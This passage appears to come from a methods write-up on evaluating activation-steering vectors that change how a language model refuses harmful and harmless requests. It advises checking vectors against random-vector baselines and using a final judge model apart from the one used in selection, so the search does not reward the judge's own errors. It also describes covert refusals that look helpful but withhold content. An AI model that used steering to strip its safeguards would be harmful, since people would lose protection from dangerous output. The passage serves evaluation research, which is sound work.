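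The margin is still useful for narrowing 160 candidates to a handful. The final choice should rest on complete replies to both harmful and harmless requests, with a separate test of ability. The judge should check whether each reply gives the user what they requested. *Refuse without Refusal*, for instance, counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* recommends comparing any shift in the margin with the effect of random vectors of the same length, and scoring open-ended replies independently of the multiple-choice results. Scores from its panel of three judge models had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on 180 replies. The final judge should also differ from any model that helped build or choose the vector, since otherwise the search may have favoured vectors that score well because of that judge's mistakes.
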